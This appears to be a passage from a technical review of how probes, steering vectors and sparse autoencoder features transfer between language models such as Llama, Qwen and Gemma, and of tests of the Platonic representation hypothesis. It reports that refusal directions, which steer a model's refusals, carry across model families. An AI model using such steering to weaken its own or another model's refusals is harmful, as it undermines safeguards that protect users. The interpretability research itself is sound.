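usually by ridge regression. In the toy case, the two neutral texts are enough to find M (with b set to zero). The result sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is B's truth direction, although neither text had a truth label.

A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and v becomes Mv. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that probes need a different rule. To use A's probe w in B, we translate B's activation into A's coordinates with a second map, N, and then apply w. Since w·(N·h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B, the carried probe is Nᵀw. The two rules give the same vector for a pure rotation, but not in general. Suppose a third model stores A's activation (x, y) as (2x, y).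 The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1), which computes x + y, becomes (½, 1).

### Stitching models of one family

Model stitching runs a text through the early layers of one model, maps the activations into the activation space of another, and finishes the computation in the second model's later layers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with three pairs: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

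The stitched models still predicted text, but less well. Feeding the smaller model's activations into the larger model raised the loss above the larger model's own by 11% for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma. Feeding the larger model's activations into the smaller one raised the loss by 8–17%. A linear map from a narrow model can reach only part of a wider model's activation space, which may explain some of the increase when going from smaller to larger.

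The success of individual vectors varied:

- **Probes:** across eight classification tasks, a probe from Pythia 70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained on the larger model.
- **Steering vectors:** vectors for switching Gemma's replies into another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.
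- **Sparse autoencoder features:** a carried dictionary was worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting from it cut the computation needed to train a good one by 30–50%.

In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings that have no counterpart in a smaller model.

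In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Bello, Das and colleagues also carried steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. A carried refusal vector had much the same effect as the 9B model's own. For most of the multiple-choice behaviours that Tan and colleagues had assembled, the carried vector's effects on individual questions were highly correlated with those of the 9B model's own vector. But models in one family share a tokenizer and similar training data, so these results are little evidence of whether vectors can be carried between families, such as from Llama to Qwen.

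### From Llama to Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker tested that case directly with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between every pair of models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, with no labels for truth or sentiment, and then used the maps to carry truth and sentiment directions from one model to another.

The carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5). If the target's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe scores about 0.88 to 0.93. The carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, measured at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. Steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair. Part of this gap arises because AUROC can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On the d′ scale, which has no such ceiling,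 the carried probes kept 65–79%.

This result is hard to explain if all the models have in common is that each has some direction for truth. If the direction's position relative to the rest of the activations were unrelated in the two models, a map fitted on Wikipedia would send Llama's truth vector to an irrelevant direction in Qwen, and the AUROC would be near 0.5. But the shared structure may not concern truth itself. A probe that partly detects how true and false answers are worded would also transfer, because both models receive the same words.

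Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, covered more models: 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried three directions between all 110 ordered pairs, leaving out targets where a model's own direction didn't work. The refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction picks the answer with the highest projection, and the sentiment direction classifies reviews. For the first two, they report

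recovery = (effect of carried direction − no direction) / (effect of target's own direction − no direction).

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, science exams (ARC) | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts like those used for the direction | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
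| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means the direction picked answers less accurately than the model did without it.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences to coverage. If the neutral texts in the toy case had been at (0, 1) and (0, 3), nothing in them would show how A's first number maps to B, and ridge regression would send the truth direction to zero. Real maps also fail outside their training material. Maps fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new questions about that subject and −1.94 on other subjects. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a carried direction approaches the target model's own direction as coverage improves, if the two models correspond linearly on the texts in question.

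The 102% is less impressive than it looks as evidence of shared geometry, because part of it is built in. If a map reproduces B's activations for harmful and harmless requests, then by linearity it must also send A's difference of means to B's:

M(μ⁺_A − μ⁻_A) = μ⁺_B − μ⁻_B.

This would hold even if the models had little else in common. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of what the two activation spaces share. Adding relevant texts is still useful in practice because it reduces the labelling needed. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one trained directly in the target model on 10 labelled reviews. For refusal, adding relevant texts saved no labelling, because sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless already labels them.

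When the map was fitted on relevant texts, refusal directions transferred as well between families as within them, and a direction from Llama 3.2 1B could steer Llama 3.1 70B. Other studies are less favourable. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that refusal steering from a small Llama model worked far better in larger Llama models than in Qwen 2.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed in which a transferred direction for misaligned behaviour changed the output of models from four families, but random directions changed it about as much.

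Transfer can also look successful when the target model's own vectors barely beat the baseline, and a test like that can't show much about transfer. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models reported success rates of 71.0% for carried vectors, 68.0% for the target's own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The carried vectors' advantage wasn't statistically significant.

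None of these studies carried a direction from one major generation to the next, such as from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma have worked, so transfers between generations likely would too, but how much of the effect would remain is unknown.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that all capable models are converging on the same representation, even when some learn from text and others from images. This would make transfer between families less surprising. They think the shared representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. They argue that as models take on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them, and that large networks tend to find the simplest ones that do.

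Their measure avoids fitting a map. For each item i, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model's activations and computes the share they have in common:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If each item has ten neighbours in each model and the two models share four of them, the score is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. But the score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

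Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. In a wide model, random activations are all nearly perpendicular, so the tables of similarities from two unrelated models look alike. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among them tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating each comparison with the items shuffled. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole sets of similarities. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were.

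*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement isn't only local. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections and compared which items were linked. More capable models also shared more of these links, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the linked distances to match more closely.

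Shared neighbours don't guarantee that a linear map can carry a direction from one model to another. If one model places the years of a century on a straight line and another places them on an arc, each year keeps its neighbours, but no linear map turns the line into the arc. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide evidence more closely related to steering. For each of thousands of words, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to write that word. They then compared the similarities among these directions across 23 base models from five families. The agreement score in late layers was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

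They then fitted a single rotation between models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 others. The carried directions had similar side effects on other words to the target model's own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78. Much of this agreement comes from the output layer, though, since the models' output vectors for words already agreed at 0.64. The directions tested were also for writing particular words, such as "elephant", and these are simpler than a direction for truth.

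### Which changes count as leaving a representation the same

Whether two models share a geometry depends on which differences between them we allow. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the transformations they treat as only a change of description. A set of transformations that can be combined and undone is called a group.

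| Transformations that leave a representation "the same" | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether a linear function can separate two classes, and the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | Also angles, cosine similarities and nearest neighbours |
| Rotation or reflection and a shift | Also lengths and distances |

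A claim about a model has to hold under every transformation that can be absorbed into the weights without changing what the model computes, so the researcher can't choose the group of transformations freely. In attention, for example, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the query vectors, so a cosine similarity between two keys isn't a property of the model's computation. Murphy and Brostow show that normalisation in the residual stream allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling (and, in some models, a harmless shift). Cosine similarities between directions there are therefore meaningful within one model.

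The loosest standard can be too easy to meet. Yao and colleagues point out that if activations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, a linear map can generally match any two models perfectly on those texts. The map, like a probe, must therefore be judged on texts that were not used to fit it.

By the loosest standard, the evidence from Llama, Qwen and Gemma supports a partly shared geometry for truth and sentiment, because probes transferred between models with a moderate loss, using maps fitted without the concepts' labels or datasets. The truth cones found in Qwen and Gemma show only that such cones exist in more than one model, since nobody mapped one onto another. The evidence that angles also match is narrower and comes from directions for single words and from the similar arrangement of emotion vectors across several families. Tests of the Platonic hypothesis are mostly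 evidence against the still stricter claim that distances match.
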